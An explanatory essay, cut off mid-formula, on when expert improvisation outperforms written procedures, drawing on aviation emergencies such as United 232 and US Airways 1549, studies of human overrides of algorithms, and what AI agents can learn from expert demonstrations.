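# When expert human improvisation beats the procedure, and how AI should learn from it

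## Procedures, improvisation and an AI agent's options in a rare emergency

Airlines, hospitals and automated-vehicle operators write procedures for what their staff or machines should do when something fails. These procedures work for most of the problems their writers foresaw. Occasionally an emergency falls outside them, and a skilled person improvises a better response than the written one. Engineers who build AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions on their own, would like those agents to learn from such people. How much the agents can learn depends on how rare such cases are and how reliably anyone can recognise one.

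Qantas flight 32 is a mild example. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc in one engine burst and the debris damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes the crew's response. The cockpit's monitoring display, which lists each fault with the steps to take, filled with messages, and the crew worked through them for about 50 minutes while the aircraft circled near the airport. The second officer walked into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. After a series of messages about the fuel system, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they doubted the system was intact. They landed safely. On the ground, a different engine would not shut down, and the airport's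 fire service had no procedure for that. After the normal methods failed, firefighters drowned the engine with foam.

In 50 minutes of following procedures, the crew departed from them only once, when they refused to make a transfer. The safe landing does not prove that the refusal was necessary, since the transfer might have done no harm.

A *procedure* is a written rule or checklist for what to do in a given situation, including a company's rules for its staff or its AI agents. *Improvisation* is an action that someone works out during the event and that either departs from an applicable procedure or is not prescribed by one. The foam and the refused fuel transfer are both examples of improvisation.

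An AI agent may have procedures to follow, but it also has a *learned policy*, a mapping from situations to actions that it acquired in training. Engineers can train this policy through *imitation learning*, in which the system learns to act as a skilled person did from *expert demonstrations*, records of what that person saw and did. This works best when the system later meets situations like the recorded ones. A rare emergency almost always involves *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets. The system's own small errors can also lead it step by step into situations unlike any in the demonstrations. A common response to this danger is *conservatism*, which means preferring, when the outcome is uncertain, actions that are familiar, reversible or well supported by data.

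### Four options and their costs

An agent in an emergency can follow the procedure, move to a safe fallback, ask a human, or depart from the procedure. The Qantas crew did some of each in a single flight. Each option is sometimes a mistake, with different consequences for each.

Pilots' reports show that applying a procedure in the wrong situation can make an emergency worse. *Emergency and abnormal situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) reviewed 107 reports that pilots sent to a voluntary American reporting system between January 1999 and July 2000. One crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing out and turned to the hydraulic-failure checklist, which was written for an aircraft in flight. Their aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot pointed out that on a Boeing 757 on the ground, the correct response to smoke includes switching off the fan that provides most of the cooling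 for the electronic equipment, so the equipment may overheat as well.

A fallback gives time to think, but the emergency can get worse in the meantime. Circling near Singapore was suitable because the aircraft was still controllable and had ample fuel, and the crew kept reviewing the decision. If a fire had been spreading behind the panels, circling could have killed everyone on board. An automated vehicle's fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that it should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The manoeuvre to reach that state can itself injure someone, as a Cruise robotaxi's did in October 2023.

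Asking a human takes time and attention, and the human may be pursuing a different aim. Qantas messaged the crew of flight 32 about the failures its staff could see, but the crew only had time to acknowledge the message. In one of the reports Burian and Barshi read, a controller told a crew with an emergency to fly a full circle to keep clear of other traffic. The crew complied but later called the instruction unacceptable.

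Anyone who departs from a procedure loses the benefit of whatever testing and past experience went into it. One crew in the same sample skipped the smoke goggles and turned out not to need them. If the smoke had thickened, they would have had to take off their oxygen masks to put the goggles on. They would not have learned from the outcome that they had taken a risk.

Only 22 of the 107 reports described what Burian and Barshi call textbook emergencies, which usually involve a single fault that crews have practised well in the simulator and that has a well-written checklist. Crews handled 19 of those 22 smoothly. In most of the other 85, the crew's response or the material they relied on fell short. These are unverified accounts that pilots chose to send in, so the proportions are weak evidence about emergencies in general and no evidence about flights in general. They do suggest that once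 something has gone badly wrong, it is not unusual for the checklist to fit the event poorly.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified departure from a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. Suppose a formula uses general facts about a professor to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it is usually right. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep to the formula, because the broken leg is decisive, easy to verify, and so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include it.

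Meehl meant this as an exception, because formulas usually outperform experts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies comparing experts with formulas. No more than 5 per cent of the studies favoured the expert. An expert therefore needs a fact as decisive as the broken leg to justify overriding a formula, but in practice many weaker facts feel just as decisive.

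Bail decisions show how large that difficulty is. In one large American city, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again, and it recommends release or detention. Judges may overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether the judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. A judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct without being a worse predictor, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' records.

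Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to toss a coin. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the 10 per cent who beat the algorithm did so through their use of information it lacked. Better and worse judges treated the information it did have in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

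Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a system on expert demonstrations, because choosing experts by experience, the obvious method, would have failed here. However, the number of judges is small, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats a result of this kind from 62 judges as only suggestive.

People do better when the formula has plainly gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. For the highest-risk cases, an investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline one. Some time after the launch in 2016, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong inputs into the model, often zeros in place of real records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*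 (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to compare with the score. Most of the errors were small, and the study tested whether people notice a faulty score, which is easier than improving on a sound one, as people had to do in the bail study.

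Records of expert behaviour may not reveal which departures were good. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that flagged students at risk. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and ticked what they did in each on a list of 20 actions. For five of these actions, the advisers' choices were related to how students later fared in a way that the algorithm's data could not explain. On that basis, about two in three interventions plausibly resulted from expert targeting. But Schechtman and colleagues also proved that observational data alone can never establish such targeting. For instance, an adviser might be good at sensing which students will succeed and offer them help that makes no difference.

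Better records make it somewhat easier for AI to learn from expert improvisation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on cases where doctors reject its advice, and calls for logging what the doctor did instead and how the patient fared. If the log records only the rejection, engineers can't compare the AI's advice with the doctor's choice.

### Failing to adapt and adapting badly

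Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, described the same problem from the perspective of the person using the checklist. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do the job, and safety comes from following its if-then rules. In the second, a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from skill in judging when it applies. Dekker favours the second view. He notes that most items on a before-landing checklist are mechanical enough to automate, but no airliner fully automates the list because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities.

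People who meet a surprise can go wrong in two ways. They can follow the procedure despite signs that they should do something else, and others will then blame them for rigidity. Or they can adapt without knowing enough about the situation, and if that ends badly, others will blame them for breaking the rules. Dekker's example of rigidity is the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire, where the firefighters who died were those who kept their tools, as their organisation required.

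Dekker also argues that studying accidents alone cannot show that breaking rules is dangerous. Investigators often find broken rules before an accident, and this is a common argument for strict compliance, but uneventful work contains about as many broken rules. Although Dekker does not press the point, famous rescues likewise cannot show that improvising is safe, because improvisations that made no difference or made things worse rarely become famous.

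Dekker's main aviation example has not held up well. In September 1998 the crew of Swissair flight 111 smelled something odd in the cockpit, then saw smoke, and turned towards Halifax. Relying on a newspaper account, Dekker describes a co-pilot who wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early and a captain who insisted on the checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* gives reason to doubt that following the checklists caused the deaths. The fire was spreading above the ceiling, in an area without detectors, and the crew did not know about it. The investigators calculated a descent starting from the crew's first urgency call, about 17 minutes before the crash, and concluded that even then the aircraft could not have landed safely at Halifax.

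A writer in the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) disputed this. He tried several diversions in an MD-11 simulator and maintained that there had been time to land. But he assumed an earlier and more aggressive diversion by pilots who knew how serious the fire was, and these pilots did not know. The case is better evidence of how little a crew may know when it has to choose than of a failure to adapt.

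Dekker's point about pressure still holds. If an organisation punishes departures from procedure, its people will wait for more evidence before they adapt, and will more often adapt too late. If it simply gives them more freedom, they will more often adapt badly. Because either change reduces one error by increasing the other, Dekker argues for training people to recognise when a situation calls for adapting and when it doesn't.

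### The arithmetic of rare departures

When situations that need a departure from procedure are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one situation in 10,000 needs a departure, and that an agent's detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Over 10,000 situations, it will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An agent that departs from procedure at every alarm will therefore make about 111 unwarranted departures for each warranted one.

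Whether it should depart anyway depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the situation needs a departure, given the alarm. Let B be the gain over following the procedure if it does, and C the harm if it does not. Departing then brings an expected gain of p·B and an expected loss of (1−p)·C, so it pays only when

p·B > (1−p)·C

or, put differently, when B/C exceeds (1−p)/p. With the figures above, B must be more than about 111 times C.

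Some actions do meet that high standard. If the Qantas aircraft's fuel system had been sound after all, the crew could still have started a transfer later, so C was probably small, while B might have been the survival of the aircraft. An untested manoeuvre close to the ground might not meet the standard, because C may be as large as B.

A better detector lowers the required ratio, but nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. Catching every case instead of 90 per cent only lowers it from 111 to 100.

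| False alarms | Unwarranted departures per 10,000 situations | Chance that an alarm is real | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 111 × C |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 11 × C |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% | 1.1 × C |

The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the agent consults the detector only once something has clearly failed, and one such situation in ten needs a departure. The original detector's alarms are then right about 91 per cent of the time, and departing is worthwhile even if B is only a tenth of C. In practice the false-alarm rate is also less certain than the table implies. Engineers measure it on recorded situations, and distribution shift may make it far higher in an emergency.

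Rarity also distorts training. If a perfect expert would depart from the procedure in only one situation out of 10,000, a system that always followed it would agree with the expert in the other 9,999, and missing the exception would barely lower its average agreement score.

Suppose the agent can ask a human who always answers correctly and in time, and let K be the delay and effort each question takes. Asking then beats following the procedure when p·B is greater than K, and beats departing from it at once when (1−p)·C is greater than K. In the first example, (1−p)·C is almost equal to C. For an agent with a poor detector and a little time, asking will often be the best of the four options. The assumption that the human always answers correctly and in time is weak, because whoever answers will get roughly a hundred false alarms for every real one. A pilot in Burian and Barshi's sample wrote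 about a cargo smoke alarm with a history of false warnings, and expected some crews to start ignoring it.

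## United Airlines 232: a crew steers with engine thrust

On 19 July 1989, the pilots of United Airlines flight 232 lost all their flight controls and improvised a way to steer with the engines. Their McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet on the way from Denver to Chicago when the engine in its tail broke apart. For the next 44 minutes, they had only the thrust of the two wing engines to control the aircraft. They brought it to the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where it struck the runway with its right wing down, broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

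Accounts of the accident give either 111 or 112 deaths. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) counts 111, one flight attendant and 110 passengers. The higher count includes another passenger, who died of his injuries 31 days after the crash. The official figures list his injuries as serious because American rules count an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days.

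### A failure without a procedure

The pilots of a DC-10 move its control surfaces with hydraulic pressure. The elevators on the tail raise and lower the nose, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. Three separate hydraulic systems power these surfaces. The aircraft can fly and land with only one system working, but if all three fail, the pilots have no mechanical backup.

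A crack had been growing for years from a manufacturing flaw in a titanium disc at the front of the tail engine. It was about half an inch long when United's inspectors missed it 760 flights before the accident. When the disc burst, fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems. The break-up also tore away parts of the third system, whose pumps were mounted on the failing engine.

The crew began with the checklist for shutting down an engine. As they worked through it, the second officer, Dudley Dvorak, saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The first officer, William Records, said he could not control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn. The captain, Alfred Haynes, took over and found that the controls did nothing. He reduced thrust on the left engine, and the aircraft began to roll level. The crew also lowered a small wind-driven generator into the airstream to run a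 backup pump, but hydraulic power did not return.

The crew had no procedure for a total loss of hydraulic control. The NTSB reported that the manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had all considered it too unlikely to need one. The closest the crew had come in training was a simulator exercise in which two of the three hydraulic systems fail. They radioed United's maintenance centre for help, but its staff could tell them nothing they did not already know. United's flight operations office later sent a message through a dispatcher to ask whether they could land at Lincoln, Nebraska, which had a longer runway, but it arrived too late to change the plan.

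Like Meehl's broken leg, the failure was decisive and easy to verify, so the hard part was finding an action that worked. With gauges at zero and dead controls, there was almost no chance of a false alarm. The crew lost very little by departing from procedure, since no procedure gave them a way to steer, and they had no safe fallback because the aircraft would not hold a steady course for long.

Another crew had tried to steer with thrust before United 232. In 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead gave way on a Japanese Boeing 747, and the aircraft lost all four of its hydraulic systems. The crew tried to control it with unequal engine power, but it crashed, killing more than 500 people.

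### Four pilots divide the work

About ten minutes after the failure, a flight attendant told Haynes that an off-duty DC-10 instructor in first class had offered to help. Haynes invited the instructor, Dennis Fitch, to the cockpit at once. Fitch first went back to look at the wings through the cabin windows and saw that the control surfaces were not moving. Haynes then gave him the throttles so that Haynes and Records could keep working the flight controls. Fitch used both hands because the two engines needed different settings.

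Dvorak talked to the maintenance centre, dumped fuel and went to the back of the cabin to inspect the tail. Records handled some of the radio calls and suggested headings and descents, and Haynes made the decisions. The crew still used procedures where they applied, including the one for lowering the landing gear without hydraulic pressure. The NTSB saw their teamwork as a sign of the value of cockpit resource management. United had run this training, which teaches crews to share information and use all available help, for about a decade.

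Popular accounts say that Fitch had practised throttle-only flight in a simulator after the Japanese crash, but this is unconfirmed. If he had, he was applying a prepared skill, and the flight is a weaker example of improvisation. The NTSB's summary of his career mentions nearly 3,000 hours in the DC-10 and recent training as a captain on the type, but no such practice. Fitch told investigators that he drew on landings without flaps or slats, the surfaces that extend from a wing to help it fly slowly. He knew from these that he would have to use power to control the descent.

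### Why steering with thrust is hard

An aircraft in steady flight produces lift equal to its weight, and lift grows with speed. Pilots adjust the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to set the speed at which the two balance, called the *trim speed*. On flight 232 the stabiliser could not move, so the trim speed was fixed. Opening the throttles made the aircraft climb and closing them made it descend, but after either change it returned to roughly the same speed, so the crew could not slow down for landing in the normal way.

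The aircraft did not hold its trim speed either. Suppose a gust leaves it slightly slow. Lift falls below weight, so the aircraft descends and gains speed. It overshoots the trim speed, lift exceeds weight, and the aircraft climbs, losing speed until the cycle restarts. This slow exchange of height and speed is the *phugoid*. In normal flight, small elevator movements remove it before a pilot notices.

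A simple model gives its period. Assume that the aircraft's kinetic and potential energy add up to a constant and that lift is proportional to the square of the speed. Let V be the trim speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and h the height above the level at which the aircraft flies at exactly V. At height h the speed v satisfies v² = V² − 2gh, so lift falls short of weight by the fraction 2gh/V². The resulting vertical acceleration is −2g²h/V², which always pushes the aircraft back towards h = 0, as a spring does with a weight. The period T of such an oscillation is

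T = √2·π·V/g

In its last 20 seconds, flight 232 averaged 215 knots, about 400 km/h. At that speed, T is about 50 seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of about a minute for large jets.

A pilot can damp the phugoid with the throttles, but only with careful timing. In an April 1990 letter reprinted by the NTSB, the manufacturer, Douglas, advised DC-10 operators that pilots should add power just as the nose is coming down and cut it as soon as the nose starts to rise. The nose comes down near the top of each swing, when the aircraft is high and slow, and rises near the bottom, when it is low and fast. A pilot who adds power at the bottom because the ground looks close will make the next swing larger.

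The crew also had to steer with the same two throttles. More thrust on the right engine swings the nose to the left. Because a DC-10's wings are swept back and angled upwards, the aircraft then rolls left and turns. The damage kept pulling Flight 232 to the right, so the crew had to keep the right engine's thrust well above the left's just to hold the wings level.

All these effects were slow. The NTSB estimated that a manoeuvre made with thrust could lag by as much as 20 to 40 seconds, or a third to two thirds of a phugoid cycle. A correction that suited the aircraft's motion when Fitch moved the throttles could take effect after the motion had reversed. He also had to anticipate what the landing would need, because changes made in the last 20 to 40 seconds could not take full effect before touchdown.

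The controllers had planned for a runway 9,000 feet long. The aircraft lined up with a closed runway 6,600 feet long, and Haynes continued because left turns were difficult. Eighteen seconds before impact, he called for the throttles to be closed, as pilots normally do before touching down. Fitch replied that he couldn't do it without losing control. At about 100 feet, the nose dropped and the right wing went down. The aircraft had been descending at an average of 1,620 feet a minute, and at that rate it would reach the ground in less than four seconds.

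The Douglas letter gives some support to Fitch's refusal to cut power, though it doesn't establish that keeping the power on saved anyone. It explains that a DC-10's nose may drop within about 100 feet of the ground, and it advises pilots without elevator control to add power there, even if they touch down faster.

### The NTSB's simulator study

After the accident, the NTSB investigated whether DC-10 crews could learn to land in this condition. It used a simulator programmed to behave like the damaged aircraft and checked it against flight recorder data. Airline captains, instructors and test pilots qualified on the DC-10 then flew the same emergency in the simulator.

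These pilots could change the aircraft's heading and had limited influence over the angle of its nose. They could not precisely control the phugoid, a slow cycle of climbing and descending, and they had no direct control of speed. They could control any one of touchdown point, direction, speed, attitude or rate of descent, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event".

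The phugoid accounts for much of the randomness. The aircraft hits hard if it meets the runway while its nose is falling, and it may not touch down at all if the nose is rising. A pilot can try to choose where or when the aircraft touches down, but the Douglas letter describes doing both as extremely difficult.

The NTSB judged the manoeuvre "not trainable" because it involved too many unknown variables and the pilots had too little control near the ground. Practice helps when people can connect what they did with what happened, but a pilot who landed well here could not easily tell whether the technique had worked or the aircraft had happened to be at a good point in its cycle. The investigators concluded that the damaged aircraft could be flown but not landed successfully on a runway, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

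That conclusion is persuasive for flight 232, although the NTSB's account of the study omits how many pilots flew and how close their best attempts came. The study covers only one type of aircraft with one pattern of damage. In November 2003 a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft, and the crew landed it safely using thrust alone. Aviation Today (2004) considered them lucky, because the A300 is among the transport aircraft that respond best to engine power and they were flying in daylight and clear weather.

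The simulator study tested whether pilots could learn the manoeuvre. Investigators of US Airways 1549 later used simulation for a different purpose, to judge whether the crew had chosen well.

### NASA's thrust controller

NASA began work on thrust-only control in 1989. According to NASA (2001), the loss of main flight controls had killed some 1,200 people in about ten military and civilian incidents over 20 years. The agency's engineers wanted a backup system that could land a jet using only the throttles, and they called it the propulsion-controlled aircraft. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) describes the version for the MD-11, a three-engined airliner that McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10.

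The pilot no longer moves the throttles but tells a computer what path the aircraft should follow, and the computer works out the thrust. It does this in a feedback loop:

1. The pilot enters a flight path, for example a shallow descent, and a direction over the ground.
2. Sensors measure what the aircraft is actually doing.
3. The computer compares the two and changes the thrust of the engines together to correct the climb or descent, or by different amounts to correct the direction.
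4. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

Tech Briefs describes a pitch controller for the MD-11 that uses two measurements, speed and pitch angle. A simplified form of such a controller is

change in thrust = a·(commanded pitch − measured pitch) − b·(speed − trim speed)

where a and b are positive numbers that engineers choose for the aircraft. The first term adds thrust when the nose is lower than the pilot wants. The second adds thrust when the aircraft is slow and removes it when the aircraft is fast, and so damps the phugoid. This is close to the timing that Douglas recommended to pilots, but the computer applies it continuously and in small amounts. The engines respond no faster than before.

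NASA first tried the idea on an F-15 fighter. *Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system on an F-15* describes flights in which the control surfaces were all locked and pilots either moved the throttles by hand or used thumbwheels to command a computer. With the computer, they recovered the aircraft from a severe upset (an unintended departure from normal flight), then descended and landed.

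The manual flights went much worse. Kolano, who reported on the programme for FlightGlobal, writes that the test pilot Gordon Fullerton found the F-15 very difficult to control with manual throttle. Even flying it safely in cruise took practice, and the team thought a safe manual landing unlikely. In tests on several types of aircraft, pilots using the throttles by hand could keep the flight path and direction within 2 to 4 degrees. That is enough to get near an airport, but airliners normally approach a runway at an angle of about 3 degrees, so an error of this size can easily put the aircraft down short of the runway or carry it past the end.

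On 29 August 1995 Fullerton flew the MD-11 to what NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft* describes as the first two landings of a transport aircraft controlled by engine power only. The full programme included four landings in which no control surface moved. *Flight-Test Results of Propulsion-Only Emergency Control System on MD-11 Airplane* found that the system controlled pitch satisfactorily. The landings show that the engines could give research pilots enough control to land a structurally undamaged aircraft safely, but four landings are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

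Airlines did not adopt the system, even though the MD-11 needed only new software for its existing computers. One likely reason is that the emergency is so rare. Another is that the DC-10 had already received a more direct remedy. The FAA ordered airlines to fit every DC-10 by July 1991 with a valve that closes when one of the hydraulic systems starts to lose fluid. After damage like flight 232's, the valve would leave the pilots with some ailerons and a slow-moving stabiliser, which would let them lower the trim speed. Airlines that bought NASA's system as well would have been paying for a second defence against a failure that the valve had made less dangerous. Interest revived after the missile attack on the DHL aircraft, as Defense Daily reported, because missiles can destroy hydraulic systems in ways that a valve designed for one kind of engine failure may not protect against.

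### Copying the movements or learning the mechanism

An engineer could try to use imitation learning to train a system on flight 232. The flight recorder stored the aircraft's height, speed, heading, pitch and roll, along with the speed of each engine, which is much of what an expert demonstration needs. A system trained on this flight alone might learn to run the right engine much faster than the left. That was correct for an aircraft pulling to the right, but it would roll an undamaged one to the left. The record also mixes Fitch's well-timed corrections with his mistimed ones, without marking which were which, and it ends in a crash.

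With more demonstrations from aircraft that had suffered different damage, a learning system could begin to separate the general technique from the quirks of one flight. But engineers could not have collected many, because only about ten such emergencies occurred in 20 years. These involved different types of aircraft, and most of the crews crashed.

NASA's engineers based their controller on how thrust moves an aircraft. Changing thrust on all the engines together changes the climb or descent, a difference in thrust between the two sides turns the aircraft, and correctly timed thrust changes damp the phugoid. The same principles apply to a fighter and an airliner, although engineers have to find different values of a and b for each. A controller built this way can respond to situations that no pilot has demonstrated. The Douglas letter shows the same advantage on a smaller scale. It suggests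 pumping fuel towards the rear of the aircraft to lower the trim speed, and pumping it sideways to level the wings. Both suggestions follow from the physics, and the NTSB's account of the flight does not mention the crew trying either.

The flight was still useful as a demonstration, because investigators used its recorder data to check that their simulator behaved like the damaged aircraft. One flight is far too little data to train a system to imitate the crew, but it can be enough to test a model of how the aircraft responds. The flight also gave engineers a reason to take steering with thrust seriously, because the crew had kept a badly damaged airliner in the air for 44 minutes and reached an airport.

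Understanding the mechanism was not enough for human pilots to land reliably. The Douglas letter explains it in detail but warns that following the advice does not guarantee a successful landing. People moving two throttles by hand could not time the many small corrections precisely enough, but the computer could. The verdict "not trainable" therefore applied to human pilots, and engineers later automated much of what those pilots could not do.

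An important objection to treating this as a general recipe for AI is that in many other emergencies nobody has a model as reliable as the physics of flight. Engineers understood that physics well before 1989, so they could work out why the crew's actions had an effect. Without such a model, an AI agent may infer the wrong mechanism from a few successes. Acting confidently on a mistaken idea of what is happening can be worse than copying, and it can destroy a sound aircraft, as it did with Air France 447. NASA's engineers also had the protection of testing their controller on healthy aircraft, where the pilots could switch back to normal controls if it failed.

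### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

A similar emergency occurred on 25 December 2024 aboard Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190 carrying 67 people from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport says in its preliminary report, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, that the crew had lost satellite navigation and made two unsuccessful approaches to Grozny before deciding to return to Baku. Soon afterwards the aircraft lost its main controls.

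At 05:13:30 Universal Time, hydraulic pressure was normal in all three systems. Four seconds later it was zero and the control surfaces had locked in neutral, according to The Astana Times' *Preliminary Report on AZAL Crash Reveals Sonic Boom, Mid-Air Failures*. The pitch trim system then failed, and the cabin began to lose pressure. At 05:42 the crew decided to head for Aktau, across the Caspian Sea. The aircraft crashed about 5 km from the runway there at 06:28, killing 38 people, including both pilots. Twenty-nine people survived.

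The ministry published its latest findings in an interim statement on 25 December 2025, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия с воздушным судном Embraer 190*. Its experts think fragments from a warhead probably caused the damage, but they could not establish whose warhead it was. They also found that metal fragments could have made the holes in a pipe from one of the hydraulic systems. The final report had still not appeared when Azerbaijan and Russia reached a compensation agreement in April 2026, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Continues Inquiry into AZAL Aircraft Crash Near Aktau*.

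The Embraer stayed in the air for about 75 minutes after losing its controls, half an hour longer than flight 232. With the hydraulics and pitch trim gone, the crew probably steered mainly with engine thrust, but the interim statement does not describe how they used it. Investigators have decoded both the flight data and the cockpit voice recordings, so they may be able to reconstruct the throttle movements and their effects in the final report. It will be harder to learn why the pilots chose those movements. Haynes and Fitch survived and told investigators what they had been trying to do, but the Embraer's pilots died, so investigators will have to infer their reasoning from the recordings.

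## US Airways 1549: was the river better than the runway?

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people, flew into a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived. He could instead have tried to glide back to LaGuardia or to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. Investigators later flew those alternatives in a simulator, so the flight is a good case for testing whether an expert's unusual choice was better than the obvious one.

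### Three and a half minutes

The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reconstructs the flight from cockpit recordings and flight data. Times below are counted from the bird strike at 15:27:11.

| Seconds after the strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The captain switches on the engine ignition |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity |
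| 12 | He takes the controls from the first officer |
| 17 | He calls for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines |
| 19 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 3,060 feet |
| 22 | He radios that they are turning back towards LaGuardia |
| 39 | The first officer starts reading the checklist aloud |
| 60 | The captain turns down a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson |
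| 99 | He asks about Teterboro |
| 134 | He tells the controller they cannot reach Teterboro |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

No checklist fitted the emergency. The nearest was three pages long, and Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. Airbus had never considered a low-altitude version. The airline's training had the same gap. Its simulator exercise began at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine running again. Pilots learned about ditching only in the classroom.

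The third step of the checklist calls for a speed of 300 knots, so that airflow can help restart the engines. Flight 1549 never exceeded 214 knots after the strike and was too low to dive for more. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were still burning fuel but were too damaged to recover. The checklist also led him to switch off the left engine for about ten seconds, although it was still running near idle. Its core slowed from 83 to 39 per cent of its rated speed, and the crew lost whatever small thrust it had been producing.

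The crew finished nine of the 15 steps in the first part of the checklist, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, and never reached the parts on gliding and ditching. Those parts recommend the glide speed marked by a green dot on the cockpit display, but Avrenli and Dempsey (2015) argue in *Is “Green Dot” Always the Optimum Engines-Out Glide Speed* that this advice may mislead crews in some emergencies.

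Sullenberger's clearest departure from the procedure was to start the auxiliary power unit after ten seconds. Starting it was the eleventh step, so a crew working in order would not have reached it. The unit secured the electrical supply and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects against a stall. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome. It was also an easy decision, because starting the unit unnecessarily would have had almost no downside.

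The choice of the river is less clearly a departure from the procedure, because the fourth step left the crew to decide where to land. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have had nowhere else to land. Before committing to a runway, he wanted to be sure he could reach it, line up with it and stop on it. He was confident he could land on the water.

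### The simulated returns

In April 2009, the investigators took pilots to the Airbus training centre in Toulouse and had them fly the emergency in a simulator, starting just before the engines failed. The simulator reproduced the aircraft's weight and the wind and temperature on the day of the accident. The pilots knew the engines would fail and turned towards an airport immediately. They flew 20 runs, and the investigators discarded five because of bad data or malfunctions.

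| Destination | Valid runs | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

A real crew has to notice the failure, work out how bad it is and choose what to do. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in a single simulator run, in which the pilot tried to return to runway 13 and did not reach it. The NTSB concluded that ditching had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

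Only 15 runs tested an immediate turn, and eight succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 79 per cent. The failure of the single delayed run is even weaker evidence that delay mattered, because a manoeuvre that works half the time also fails on half of all first attempts. Physics gives a better reason to think the delay was decisive.

### Why half a minute matters

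An aircraft without thrust can glide only as far as its height and speed allow. Each kilometre it flies away from a runway uses up one kilometre of that range and adds another to the return. In the 32 seconds after Sullenberger called out the birds, flight 1549 travelled about 3 km, mostly north and away from LaGuardia, which reduced its margin for gliding back by roughly 6 km.

Turning back costs height as well. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, model this cost with two formulas. Let v be the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle of bank and R the glide ratio in straight flight, meaning the distance covered for each unit of height lost. In a turn the glide ratio falls to R·cos θ, and the radius of the turn is v²/(g·tan θ). Dividing the length of a half-turn by the glide ratio gives the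 height it costs:

height lost = π·v² / (g·R·sin θ)

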